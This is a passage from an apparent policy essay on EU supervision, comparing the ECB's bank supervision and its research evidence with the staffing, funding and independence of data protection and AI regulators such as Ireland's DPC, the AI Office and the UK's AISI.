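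The procedure is roundabout because of the EU treaties. Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows governments to give the ECB "specific tasks" in banking supervision. The SSM's designers could therefore use an existing institution and avoid a treaty change, which every member state would have had to ratify. But the treaties also make the Governing Council the ECB's main decision-making body, so the Supervisory Board could not have the final word. The non-objection rule lets the Supervisory Board do the substantive work while the Governing Council formally makes the decision.

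The arrangement has two drawbacks. First, the Governing Council also sets interest rates, so it might be tempted to keep rates low to help weak banks, or to supervise banks too leniently for the sake of the economy. The Regulation therefore requires separate meetings, agendas and staff for the two functions. Second, countries outside the euro can join the SSM but have no seat on the Governing Council. Bulgaria was in this position until 2026. To compensate, the Regulation lets such a country contest a draft decision and, as a last resort, leave the SSM.

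A bank that disagrees with a decision can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review, a panel of outside experts, for an opinion, which the panel must give within two months. Landeskreditbank went to this panel first. The panel had issued 44 opinions by the end of 2025, and in 12 of them it proposed changing or withdrawing the decision, or improving its reasoning. Its opinions do not bind the ECB, and banks can also go to the EU courts.

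The Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) ruled that when the ECB has the final say on a decision, only the EU courts can review that decision and any preparatory work for it by a national authority. The case concerned the purchase of a stake in a bank. The judges wanted a single review to avoid conflicting rulings. Firms and regulators still face that risk in data protection.

### One supervisor, many national laws

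The ECB has less control over the law it applies. Some EU banking law is in regulations, which apply directly in every country, but much of the rest is in directives, which each country turns into its own legislation. Under the Regulation, the ECB must apply these national versions and respect the choices that some EU regulations leave to member states. It may therefore have to treat two similar banks differently because their countries' laws differ. This affected the 2014 examination, when what counted as capital still depended partly on national choices.

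More recently, a change in Italian law removed a large part of the ECB's work on board appointments, although the ECB's own standards had not changed. Directors whom Italian banks reappointed no longer needed a new assessment unless important facts had emerged. This was the main reason the number of candidates that significant banks submitted to the ECB fell from 2,573 in 2023 to 1,557 in 2024.

National law also limits the ECB's powers. The ECB cannot fine a bank for breaking national law that implements an EU directive, and it cannot fine individuals at all. In these cases it has to ask the national authority to open proceedings, as it did four times in 2025. That year, following earlier requests from the ECB, one national authority imposed two penalties totalling €30 million, more than three times what the ECB imposed itself. Where only national law provides a supervisory power, the ECB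 can instruct the national authority to use it. This keeps the ECB in charge but adds a step, and the result still depends on what national law allows.

Only the EU courts can review the ECB's decisions. Judges in Luxembourg may therefore have to work out what a German or Italian banking statute means, even though national courts know those statutes best.

The ECB can reduce these differences through common guides and methods, but removing them requires legislation. In December 2025 its Governing Council endorsed recommendations for simplifying EU banking rules. A revised directive that applies from January 2026 sets common rules for bank mergers and some other transactions, in place of differing national ones, and makes the ECB responsible for assessing these transactions at significant banks. Each country still has to write the directive into its own law.

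## Does central bank supervision work better? The evidence

Comparing banks under the ECB with banks under national authorities would not show which supervisor does the better job, because the ECB supervises the largest banks, which differ from small ones in many other ways. American figures are also hard to interpret, because banks there can choose between a federal and a state charter, and a risky bank may pick the supervisor it expects to be more lenient. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which something other than the bank's choice determines who supervises it.

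### American banks with alternating examiners

A 1994 US law let state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, which spared the banks from being examined twice. The examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, every 12 months or, at smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) followed these banks from 1996 to 2010 and compared the ratings each bank received from state and federal examiners. The ratings run from 1 (sound) to 5.

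Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6 to one, which is a little short of the "almost twice" in the paper's abstract. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, but their lending grew just as fast.

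A tougher examiner is not necessarily a better one, because a light state check-up between thorough federal examinations might save money without harming anyone. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the state examinations were harmless, because state examiners reversed federal ratings and became relatively more lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, though a comparison between states is weaker evidence than the rotation between state and federal examiners. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency to concern for the local economy, especially unemployment, and to a shortage of money and trained staff. They found no support for the explanation that examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks.

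The banks in the study were small and healthy. Only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and their assets averaged roughly $100–160 million in 1996. Some tidied up their accounts before a federal visit, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, if federal examiners downgraded banks early because they expected the next state examiner to be lenient. Two of the four economists behind the study worked for Federal Reserve banks when CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, commented on an earlier draft (CSBS 2012), and the Federal Reserve is one of the two federal examiners in the comparison.

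The study is also relevant to mixed systems such as the SSM. Before the rotation began, federal and state examiners both examined these banks in every period. Supervision became more lenient when they started taking turns, so alternating weakened the stricter supervisor's influence.

### Measuring the ECB's effect

Europe has no such rotation. Most of the banks concerned moved to ECB supervision together in November 2014, so researchers compare how they changed with how other banks changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

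Suppose two banks lend to the same firm. Each gives the loan a risk weight, which is the percentage of the loan that counts when the supervisor calculates how much capital the bank needs.

| | Risk weight before | Risk weight after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A, which moves to the ECB | 50% | 58% | +8 points |
| Bank B, which stays with its national authority | 60% | 61% | +1 point |
| Difference between the changes | | | 7 points |

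Bank A's risk weight rose by eight points after it moved to ECB supervision. Bank B's rose by one point without any change of supervisor, perhaps because the firm had become a worse risk. Subtracting that point leaves seven as the estimated effect of the move. Comparing only the figures in the "after" column would make the ECB seem the more lenient supervisor, because Bank A still has the lower risk weight.

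The method assumes that both banks would have changed by the same amount if neither had moved. It gives misleading results if something else affected only the large banks at about the same time. The ECB's year-long examination of 130 banks, just before it took over, is an obvious candidate.

### German banks: stricter but less well informed

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) applies this method to 43 German banks that calculate risk weights with their own models. Of these, 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the German authorities. The paper uses the German central bank's loan register to compare what different banks reported about the same borrower between 2008 and 2017.

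For the same borrower, risk weights at the banks that moved to ECB supervision rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those at the banks that stayed under national supervision. Actual losses on the loans did not change, so the likely cause is a stricter supervisor rather than riskier lending. The result holds when the run-up to the takeover, including the ECB's examination, is excluded. A test using a false dividing line of €15 billion, below the real one, found no effect, as expected.

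Before the move, under German supervision, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same firms, although they lost more on those loans. The gap disappeared after the ECB took over. Troubled banks had not received the same leniency, so Haselmann and colleagues suspect that German supervisors were serving their own interests, for example by keeping on good terms with possible future employers. But risk weights are weak evidence of motive, and the supervisors may simply have lacked the expertise to challenge a large bank's model.

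The make-up of the supervisory teams also seems to have mattered. The ECB was short of staff at first, and at some of the smaller banks it supervised, the coordinator was the only team member who did not come from the German authorities. Leaving out these smaller banks raises the estimated effect to 8.4 points. Among medium-sized banks, those with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area had slightly fewer German supervisors on their teams, and their risk weights rose by more. This last group is very small, but all three comparisons show an effect in the same direction.

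The ECB's strictness came with some loss of information. A good risk model ranks the borrowers who later default as the riskiest. On a scale where 0 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models of the banks that stayed with the German authorities improved from 0.52 to 0.58, while those of the larger banks under the ECB fell from 0.63 to 0.61. The larger banks' models were still better, and a bank's model is only an indirect measure of what its supervisor knows. But the ECB banks' risk estimates also came to vary less between borrowers, which suggests that the ECB was asking for more caution about all borrowers without telling good risks from bad ones any better.

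Some of the risk also moved elsewhere. Banks under the ECB cut their lending by about 10% relative to other banks lending to the same firm, and smaller banks took on more of the risky borrowers and almost all the risky corporate bonds. Small banks are easier to wind up if they fail, but their risk management is often less sophisticated. Total lending fell by less than 10%, because the method counts a loan that moves from an ECB bank to a comparison bank twice, once as a loss and once as a gain.

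### Fifteen countries and later studies

Germany's experience might be unusual because the country has strong institutions and many small banks. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) combines the loan registers of 15 European countries, with more than 280 million observations from 2012 to 2017. It measures a firm's riskiness by the share of its loans in arrears, and uses countries outside the euro, where the supervisor had not changed, for comparison.

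Banks that moved to ECB supervision lent less to risky firms. For a firm one standard deviation riskier than average, lending fell by about 8% in the countries hit hardest by the debt crisis, such as Italy and Spain, and by 5% elsewhere. Firms with no loans in arrears received 11–15% more credit. This is better than a general cut in lending, because banks that keep lending to failing firms are often trying to avoid admitting a loss.

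The effect was larger in countries with weaker public institutions. It did not depend on how worried investors were about a country's debt, which suggests that the ECB was making up for a lasting weakness in national supervision rather than for the crisis. The effect was also strongest at very large banks, but no stronger at the biggest bank in each country, where one would expect a larger effect if local champions had captured their supervisors. A later version, *Supranational Banking Supervision, Credit Supply and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2024), adds the skill and resources of national supervisors to the explanation. It also repeats the comparison using only the three smallest ECB banks and the three largest nationally supervised banks in each country, which addresses much of the concern about differences in bank size.

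Three ECB economists contributed to this research, which uses confidential data that only they and a few others can see. The ECB was also buying bonds and cutting interest rates in the same years. The study tries to separate the effects of those policies from the effects of central supervision, but they overlap heavily.

*The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers* (Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer, 2026), the most recent study, covers 3,804 banks in 18 euro-area countries from 2010 to 2021. Banks under the ECB had more capital and were further from insolvency. Their loan growth was also steadier, with swings about 17% smaller than otherwise expected. The estimates for bad loans and average loan growth were both negative but too uncertain to support firm conclusions. The effects disappeared when other large banks were treated as if the ECB supervised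 them. The steadying effect was somewhat stronger where national supervisors had been less well trained, which is consistent with the other European studies.

Baum and colleagues rightly call their results descriptive rather than causal. Most of the comparison banks are tiny, and excluding the smaller half of the sample shrinks the estimated effect. Baum and colleagues also find that shocks to large banks did less harm to economic growth after 2014, but much else changed between the two periods besides who supervised the banks.

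Other studies mostly agree. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision* (Avignone, Altunbas and colleagues, 2021) found that credit risk fell more under the ECB in a sample of 746 banks. *The effect of supranational banking supervision on the financial sector*, by Loipersberger, found that banks' share prices rose slightly on news of the SSM, though a gain for shareholders may not benefit the public. The clearest exception is a study of China by Gong, Lambert and Wagner, reviewed by Baum and colleagues, which found that moving bank supervision from the national to the city level led to more enforcement. Local officials are evidently not lenient everywhere, and their incentives may matter more than their distance from the bank.

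### How a stricter centre can end up knowing less

The ECB's dependence on national staff is a problem even if they report honestly, because they can still choose how thoroughly to inspect banks. *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* (Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2017) models this with a local supervisor that chooses how much effort to put into inspections and must pass on everything it finds to a central supervisor, which decides whether to intervene.

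Intervening has a cost, such as the embarrassment of taking over a national champion. The local supervisor bears more of this cost, so it would act only against very risky banks, whereas the centre would also act against moderately risky ones. An invented example with ten banks shows what follows:

- Three banks are very risky. Intervening in one brings a benefit of 10 and costs the local supervisor 6, for a net gain of 4.
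- Three are moderately risky. Intervening brings a benefit of only 4, so the local supervisor would lose 2 and prefers to leave them alone. The centre bears a cost of just 2, so it would gain 2 by acting.
- Four would like to take big risks but meet the local supervisor's standard because they are afraid of getting caught.

A local supervisor with the power to decide gains 4 from each very risky bank it finds, or 12 in total if it inspects all ten banks. It loses nothing when it finds a moderately risky bank, because it can ignore the finding. When the centre decides, the local supervisor can no longer ignore such findings and loses 2 for each moderately risky bank it uncovers, so its total gain falls from 12 to 6. In the model, the cost of inspecting rises with the square of the effort, so effort is proportional to the gain. The local supervisor therefore puts in half as much effort, and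 the centre learns less about all the banks, including the very risky ones that both supervisors want to catch.

The banks also react, which can reverse the result. The centre's standard is stricter, so the four banks in the last group would have to become even safer. If two of them decide this is too expensive and gamble on not getting caught, there are five very risky banks instead of three. The local supervisor's gain from inspecting everyone then rises to 14, higher than before the centre took over, so it puts more effort into inspecting.

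Central supervision leads to more inspection and safer banks if the central supervisor's standard is only slightly tougher than the local supervisor's. If it is much tougher, inspection falls, and the banks can end up riskier than under the local supervisor alone.

The German results don't clearly confirm the model. The banks' risk models got slightly worse, but mainly at the larger banks, whose supervisory teams had fewer German members. If reluctant national staff were the cause, the loss should have been greatest where they made up most of the team. A lack of local knowledge at the ECB seems a better explanation. Carletti and colleagues themselves point to features of the SSM that should keep national staff diligent, including inspection teams from several countries and the ECB's power to take over supervision of a smaller bank.

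### Slow escalation and borrowed staff

The European Court of Auditors has been more critical of the ECB than most of the economists have. Its 2016 report, quoted by Haselmann and colleagues, found that the ECB had badly misjudged how many staff it would need. Nobody had worked out in advance what the new system would require, and in March 2015, four months after it started, the two departments in charge of direct supervision asked for 117 more permanent posts. The auditors also criticised the ECB for relying on national authorities, which mostly led and staffed the inspections.

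In 2023 the auditors examined how the ECB supervised banks' credit risk. They concluded that it had increased its efforts but did not take tough enough action when banks failed to fix long-standing weaknesses. They also found that the extra capital it required of banks did not rise in proportion to their risks. The ECB still depended on national authorities for many of its supervisory staff.

These findings do not contradict the studies, because the ECB can be stricter than national supervisors and still not be strict enough. The economists examined whether it was stricter, and the auditors examined whether it was strict enough.

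Banks and their lawyers complain of the opposite, that the ECB asks for too much. *The SSM Is Not a Panacea* (Gauci) credits the ECB with consistent methods but objects to "bureaucratic drag" and distance from local markets. The ECB partly agrees. Following advice from outside experts, it decided in 2024 to reform its yearly review of banks, and it has since introduced a tiered system that matches its follow-up to the seriousness of each finding. *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the ECB also began to cut back the guides and letters it had built up over more than a decade. If the auditors are right about escalation, less paperwork will help only if supervisors use the time saved to press the banks that ignore them.

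### A crisis measure or a template

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, has a more basic objection, that the SSM's success does not make it a model for other industries. In his view it was an emergency measure to stop weak banks and indebted governments from dragging each other down, and it largely did so. He was writing in 2025 against a plan to let an EU agency supervise the largest crypto firms, several of which are licensed in Malta. Malta would lose influence under the plan.

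Gauci's argument is partly legal. The treaty article that let governments give the ECB its powers covers only financial supervision. A central supervisor for another industry would need a different legal basis, and the EU courts limit how much discretion lawmakers can hand to an agency on that basis. He would use central supervision only where firms can pass their losses on to others, uniform treatment is essential and states share the cost of failures. Elsewhere he prefers national authorities that agree on priorities and review one another's work.

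The legal point is strong, but the evidence does not fit the idea that central supervision helps only in a crisis. American state examiners were more lenient than federal ones over 15 mostly calm years, and the ECB's effect on risky lending varied with the quality of a country's institutions rather than with its financial distress. Gauci also goes too far in claiming that the ECB was left to decide which banks are significant, since the Regulation sets size thresholds and other criteria.

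Cost is a better reason for caution. Gentilini (2026) argues in *Data-Driven Supervision in a Decentralised Supervisory Environment* that national authorities working with shared data can supervise large numbers of scattered firms more cheaply than a central body. The argument is much weaker for an industry with only a handful of firms.

### Money laundering, the task that stayed national

When governments made the ECB responsible for supervising banks' soundness, they left anti-money-laundering supervision to national authorities. This split was awkward from the start, because laundering money can bring down a bank as quickly as making bad loans.

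In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of large-scale money laundering and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB had been supervising ABLV directly since 2014, but checking for money laundering was the Latvian authority's job.

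The largest scandal involved Danske Bank, which is Danish and so was outside the SSM. Customers abroad moved about €200 billion through its small Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, and the bank concluded in 2018 that a large part was suspicious. Authorities in Denmark, the home state, and Estonia, the host, disagreed about which of them should have acted. The European Banking Authority investigated both, but in April 2019 its board, on which the national supervisors hold the votes, rejected a proposal to find that the two authorities had broken EU law.

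National supervision was only partly to blame for these failures. The ECB might have missed the same transactions, and Danske's own managers ignored a whistleblower. But the cases show that a problem can go unaddressed by two supervisors even when each has a clear legal task, and that national authorities are reluctant to condemn one another.

The EU responded by creating a central Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which started work in Frankfurt in July 2025. It will choose about 40 banks and other financial groups in 2027 and supervise them directly from 2028. Only groups operating in at least six member states will normally be eligible, and AMLA will choose those with the highest risk of money laundering after accounting for their own controls. The ECB instead selects banks mainly by size and economic importance. Like the ECB, AMLA will use joint teams of its own and national staff,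 and national authorities will continue to supervise the remaining institutions under AMLA's oversight.

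## Money, staff and technical skill

The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is due to have about ten staff for each firm it supervises directly. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, want the same ratio for the EU's digital laws. Based on their estimate of how many companies provide general-purpose AI models, the AI Office has five to seven staff per company. This shortfall is a problem for the argument for central supervision, which rests partly on the idea that one body can gather experts whom 27 separate regulators would each struggle to hire.

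### Staff and money per firm

The ECB spent €689.8 million on banking supervision in 2025. Half went on the direct supervision of significant banks, and only €16.2 million on the oversight of smaller ones. On-site inspections cost €104.5 million, more than three times the budget of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The full cost of the SSM is higher, because national authorities pay the staff they send to the joint teams. Money is a better measure of the ECB's resources than a count of its own employees, which would leave these staff out.

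Ireland's Data Protection Commission had €29.12 million in 2025 and 295 staff at the end of the year. Its funding rose by about €1 million, or less than 4%, while new cases rose by 45% to 16,160. Many people used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the files longer and more complex.

The European Commission's teams for the digital laws are smaller. The Balanced Economy Project's *Urgent Call for Strict Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2024) put the number of DMA staff at 80. Zenner and Koomen give a staffing shortfall of 76% for DMA supervision, which would mean the Commission has filled about a quarter of the posts it needs. They expect its enforcement units for the DMA, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act to have roughly 350 people in total, but this is a planned figure.

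In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. In December 2024 the Office had around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought it needed more than 200.

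Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams have 72 between them, and would have 110 if they received all the proposed posts. Zenner and Koomen use their ten-to-one ratio to estimate that 140 are needed for AI models and some related data rules. These estimates come from people who want stronger enforcement, and nobody has yet supervised frontier developers for long enough to know how much work it involves. But even 140 would be almost double the present number.

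The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a national body that tests advanced models. It has no law like the AI Act to enforce, but it employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts AISI's starting funds at £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

| Body | Staff or money | Large firms | Per firm |
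|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, all costs charged to significant banks, 2025 | €659.1 million | 113 | €5.8 million |
| ECB, direct supervision only, 2025 | €346.3 million | 113 | €3.1 million |
| Irish DPC, 2025 | 295 staff, €29.1 million | 20–24 | 12–15 staff, €1.2–1.5 million |
| Commission, DMA, 2024 | 80 staff | 7 | 11 staff |
| Commission, DMA, DSA and AI Act, planned | 350 staff | 20–24 | 15–18 staff |
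| AI Office, compliance and safety teams, July 2026 | 72 staff | 10–14 | 5–7 staff |
| UK AISI, August 2025 | 250 staff, 90 of them technical | 5 | 50 staff, 18 of them technical |

The last column is the second column divided by the third. Zenner and Koomen estimate that 10–14 companies provide general-purpose models and that the EU's digital laws together cover 20–24 large companies. The DPC has no fixed list of large firms, so its row uses the 20–24 estimate as a rough substitute. AISI doesn't supervise any companies, so its row uses the five top developers that Epoch AI covers. Based on the same five developers, the AI Office would have 14 staff per developer.

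These ratios are only a rough guide because the duties differ so much. The DPC also deals with Irish schools and hospitals, and almost half its staff handle complaints. The DMA headcount is from 2024, when there were fewer gatekeepers. In absolute terms, AISI had more than twice as many technical staff in 2025 as the AI Office's safety team had staff in total a year later.

### Taxes, the EU budget and fees

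Irish taxpayers fund the DPC, and the fines it collects go to the Irish state. The DPC therefore has no financial reason to fine companies, but even a record fine does not pay for more investigators. The government that sets its budget is also the one that benefits most from hosting the companies. A body that relies on a national budget can still be well funded if the government cares enough about its work. AISI, which British taxpayers fund in much the same way, is an example.

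The DMA team and the AI Office depend on the EU budget, which the member states and the European Parliament agree each year within a seven-year plan. This process is slow for an AI supervisor. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, but it has to wait for the 2027 budget to learn whether it will get the extra staff to use them.

The ECB charges banks for supervision. Its Governing Council sets the budget, and once the ECB has closed its accounts for the year, it bills the banks for what it actually spent. The fees for 2025, levied in the second quarter of 2026, came to €690 million, or 0.16% of the banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. Each bank's share depends on its importance and risk. Significant banks paid 95.5% of the total, and the smaller ones paid an average of about €17,000 each.

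This arrangement lets the ECB expand when its duties grow. When a new EU law on digital resilience gave it more work, the Governing Council approved extra posts without having to ask finance ministers for the money. The ECB still caps its own spending, at €706.7 million for 2026. The fee also did not prevent the staff shortage of 2015.

Fees can also make a supervisor dependent on the firms it oversees, as Kisin and Manela's study of American banks suggests. But those banks could switch supervisors, which a significant bank in the euro area cannot do without leaving the system. The ECB does not count penalties towards the fee, so it gains nothing by fining more.

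### The Digital Services Act fee

The DSA makes the largest platforms pay for their supervision too. Each year the Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the companies, mainly by how many EU users they have. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. A company with a profit of €10 billion therefore pays at most €5 million, and one that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this leaves profitable companies to cover the cost of supervising the others.

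Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them, because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set its method for counting users. The Commission had put the method in the individual fee decisions. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and so belonged in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The court accepted that the companies owed a fee in principle, and it left the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

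The ruling suggests that a similar fee for AI developers could be challenged in court, and these companies can afford to sue. The ECB set out its method for calculating fees in a general regulation in 2014, before it sent its first bills.

The DSA fee also gives supervisors less freedom than the ECB has, because the money goes into the Commission's budget. Zenner and Koomen want to redirect the fee to an independent enforcement agency. They argue that a body with its own fee income is harder to capture, since politicians cannot cut off its funding.

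### A levy on AI developers

The AI Act contains no supervisory fee for model providers, and the DMA contains none for gatekeepers. The Commission cannot introduce such fees by itself, so the EU would have to change the law. The Balanced Economy Project asked in its letter for gatekeepers to help pay for enforcement, and Zenner and Koomen would add fees to the digital laws that lack them.

An AI levy would not have to be large. The DPC costs about €99,000 a year per employee, including rent, computers and legal bills. At that rate, Pour Demain's 160 supervisors would cost about €16 million. AI specialists are expensive and need computing power, so a more cautious guess is triple that, or €47 million. Split equally among 10–14 providers, this comes to €3.4–4.7 million each, less than the average significant bank pays the ECB.

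Charging every provider the same amount would be hard on smaller ones such as the French company Mistral, so a levy would need a sliding scale. Basing the scale on turnover or the computing power used in training would match the supervisor's workload better than basing it on profit, because a developer can run at a loss for years while it builds more capable models.

### Hiring and keeping experts

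More money alone would not solve the AI Office's recruitment problems, because the EU's rigid pay scales leave it little room to raise salaries. In 2025 it was advertising salaries of $55,000–120,000, taxed at low rates, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Unlike the AI Office, AISI can pay more than the usual civil service rates.

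Other obstacles have less to do with pay. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office can employ only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. AISI can consider people from almost anywhere for many of its technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. The Office's safety unit still had no head at the time, more than a year after the Office opened.

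The Office has nevertheless attracted some strong specialists, including people from Google, the University of Oxford and AISI. The Commission told the European Parliament in 2026 that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Some people will accept much lower pay for work they consider important, but a supervisor that relies on such people can lose them quickly.

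Temporary contracts add to that risk. In the summer of 2026 the Office was recruiting about 40 contract agents, including technology specialists and lawyers, according to Nair. These may overlap with the 38 posts in the budget proposal. Contract agents at the Commission can usually stay for no more than six years. These contracts let the Office hire people with recent industry experience, but some will leave just as they have come to know a developer well.

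### Outside experts and computing power

A supervisor can get some of the skill it lacks from outside experts. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, selected by the Commission for their up-to-date knowledge of AI. The panel advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities (Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*). It can also send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

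The panel can help with a difficult evaluation, but its members are not meant to read a developer's documents every week. Christoph also warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Zenner and Koomen are concerned about experts with undisclosed ties to the companies, and propose a public register of these ties and a waiting period before an expert can advise on a former client. These rules would further reduce the number of available experts.

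The ECB, by contrast, has been relying less on consultants. It spent €37.1 million on them for its core supervisory work in 2025, €5 million less than the year before, partly because it had hired its own staff for inspections and model investigations. The AI Office could also start with outside evaluators and later replace them with its own staff, but only if it had reliable funding for permanent posts.

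Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a supervisor can test a frontier model without training one. The AI Office can demand access to a model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. If it uses the interface, the model runs on the developer's computers, which saves the Office money but may let the developer see what the Office is testing. The Office needs its own or rented computers to test open-weight models and to run experiments that retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive.

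### Whether the centre gets more

Central supervisors do not automatically get more resources than national ones. Ireland has just over five million people, yet its data protection authority has twice as many staff as the EU's AI Office. The UK's AISI had 250 staff when the AI Office had about 125.

The ECB did, and its fee is a large part of the reason. But it also sets its own budget, and it took over supervision after a crisis that had cost governments a great deal of money. With only one such supervisor, it is impossible to say how much each of these mattered. The DSA fee suggests that income alone is not enough if another body decides how many people the supervisor can hire. A supervisor's budget can also grow without a fee, as AISI's did, although a later government could cut AISI's just as easily.

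Central supervision reliably reduces the number of experts the EU needs. If all 27 member states built a team the size of the AI Office's safety unit, they would need 1,026 people, most of them doing the same tests on the same models. There is little sign that member states would manage to build such teams. They had until 2 August 2025 to name a contact point for their existing duties under the AI Act, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had only eight.

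The AI Act requires the Commission to review the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, as Zenner and Koomen point out. The EU's next seven-year budget begins that January. Unless governments provide for the Office before then, the review could find that it needs more money after they have already allocated the budget.

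## Independence from governments and from the firms

Governments can influence a supervisor in ways other than setting its budget. A national authority may belong to a state that relies on the regulated firms for tax revenue and jobs. A central body does not belong to such a state, but it may deal with the firms' home government on other matters, and American officials have tried to use this to put pressure on the European Commission.

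### Ireland's stake in the firms

Ireland collected €34.7 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all its tax revenue, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s tax take hit record €106bn in 2025* (2026). Excluding back taxes from a court case about Apple, ten companies paid 56% of the corporation tax and foreign-owned multinationals paid 87%, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) by Revenue, the Irish tax authority. Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly alone paid an estimated 46% in 2024, The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) reports. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) regulates Apple and Microsoft for the whole EU.

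The ten largest payers of corporation tax also employ about 39,000 people in Ireland on average pay of €119,000, according to the Fiscal Council, the state's budget watchdog. Payroll taxes take around 45% of these employees' total pay, or roughly €2 billion a year, on top of about €18 billion in corporation tax.

The Irish government values these companies highly. In 2016 the Commission ordered it to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, and Ireland fought the order in court alongside the company until both lost in 2024. None of this shows that a minister has interfered in a data protection case, which the GDPR forbids. Article 52 requires authorities to act with "complete independence" and without instructions from anyone, and a government can dismiss a commissioner only on narrow grounds. But each state still chooses its own commissioners.

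### A former Meta lobbyist as commissioner

In September 2025 the Irish government chose Niamh Sweeney, a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland, as the DPC's third commissioner. Some 40 campaign groups and privacy advocates argued in a letter, published as ECPMF's *Open letter recent appointment of third commissioner at the Data Protection Commission*, that the choice disregarded Ireland's duties under the EU treaties. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about the selection process and the lack of technical experts on the panel (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment*, 2025). According to PYMNTS, documents seen by Politico showed that a lawyer for large technology companies had sat on the panel, and a rival candidate formally complained about this.

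Ireland's justice department was "fully satisfied" with the appointment of a former Meta lobbyist to the Data Protection Commission (Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*). The European Commission said it had no power to act on the appointment. It briefly appeared to be asking questions anyway, but the campaign group ICCL had misread a letter about a different complaint (RTÉ's *ICCL accepts error over letter from European Commission*). One government therefore chose a commissioner whose work affects the other 26 member states, although neither they nor the European Commission had a say in the choice.

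Bracy (2026), in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*, reports that Sweeney defended herself by pointing to her legal duties as a public officer. She also said that she had agreed with the other two commissioners to stay out of decisions about her former employers, Meta and the payments company Stripe. Her account does not make clear whether this covers all such decisions or only matters from her years at the companies, which ended in 2021 and 2022. If it covers only those matters, she could rule on Meta's AI training, which began in 2025. If it covers all decisions, the DPC has only two commissioners for cases against Meta, one of its main opponents in court.

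She also said regulators would benefit from more people with backgrounds like hers. A former colleague makes the same case in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*. The argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger for an engineer who knew how Meta's systems worked than for someone who represented the company to governments.

The DPC's strongest evidence against the charge of capture is that it has imposed more than €4 billion in fines. One of the largest was against LinkedIn, which is owned by Microsoft, one of the three biggest taxpayers. Sweeney said that 13 of the 15 large inquiries the DPC had completed were in litigation, which also counts against capture because companies rarely sue a regulator that does what they want. But the total fines overstate how strict the DPC itself is, because the European Data Protection Board forced it to raise several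 of them. The Board's votes protect against a lenient home state better than any of the rules on appointments do.

### Fines and trade talks

The European Commission has no home firm to protect, but it negotiates trade for the whole EU. Its 27 commissioners are collectively responsible for its decisions, so the trade commissioner has a say when the competition commissioner proposes a fine.

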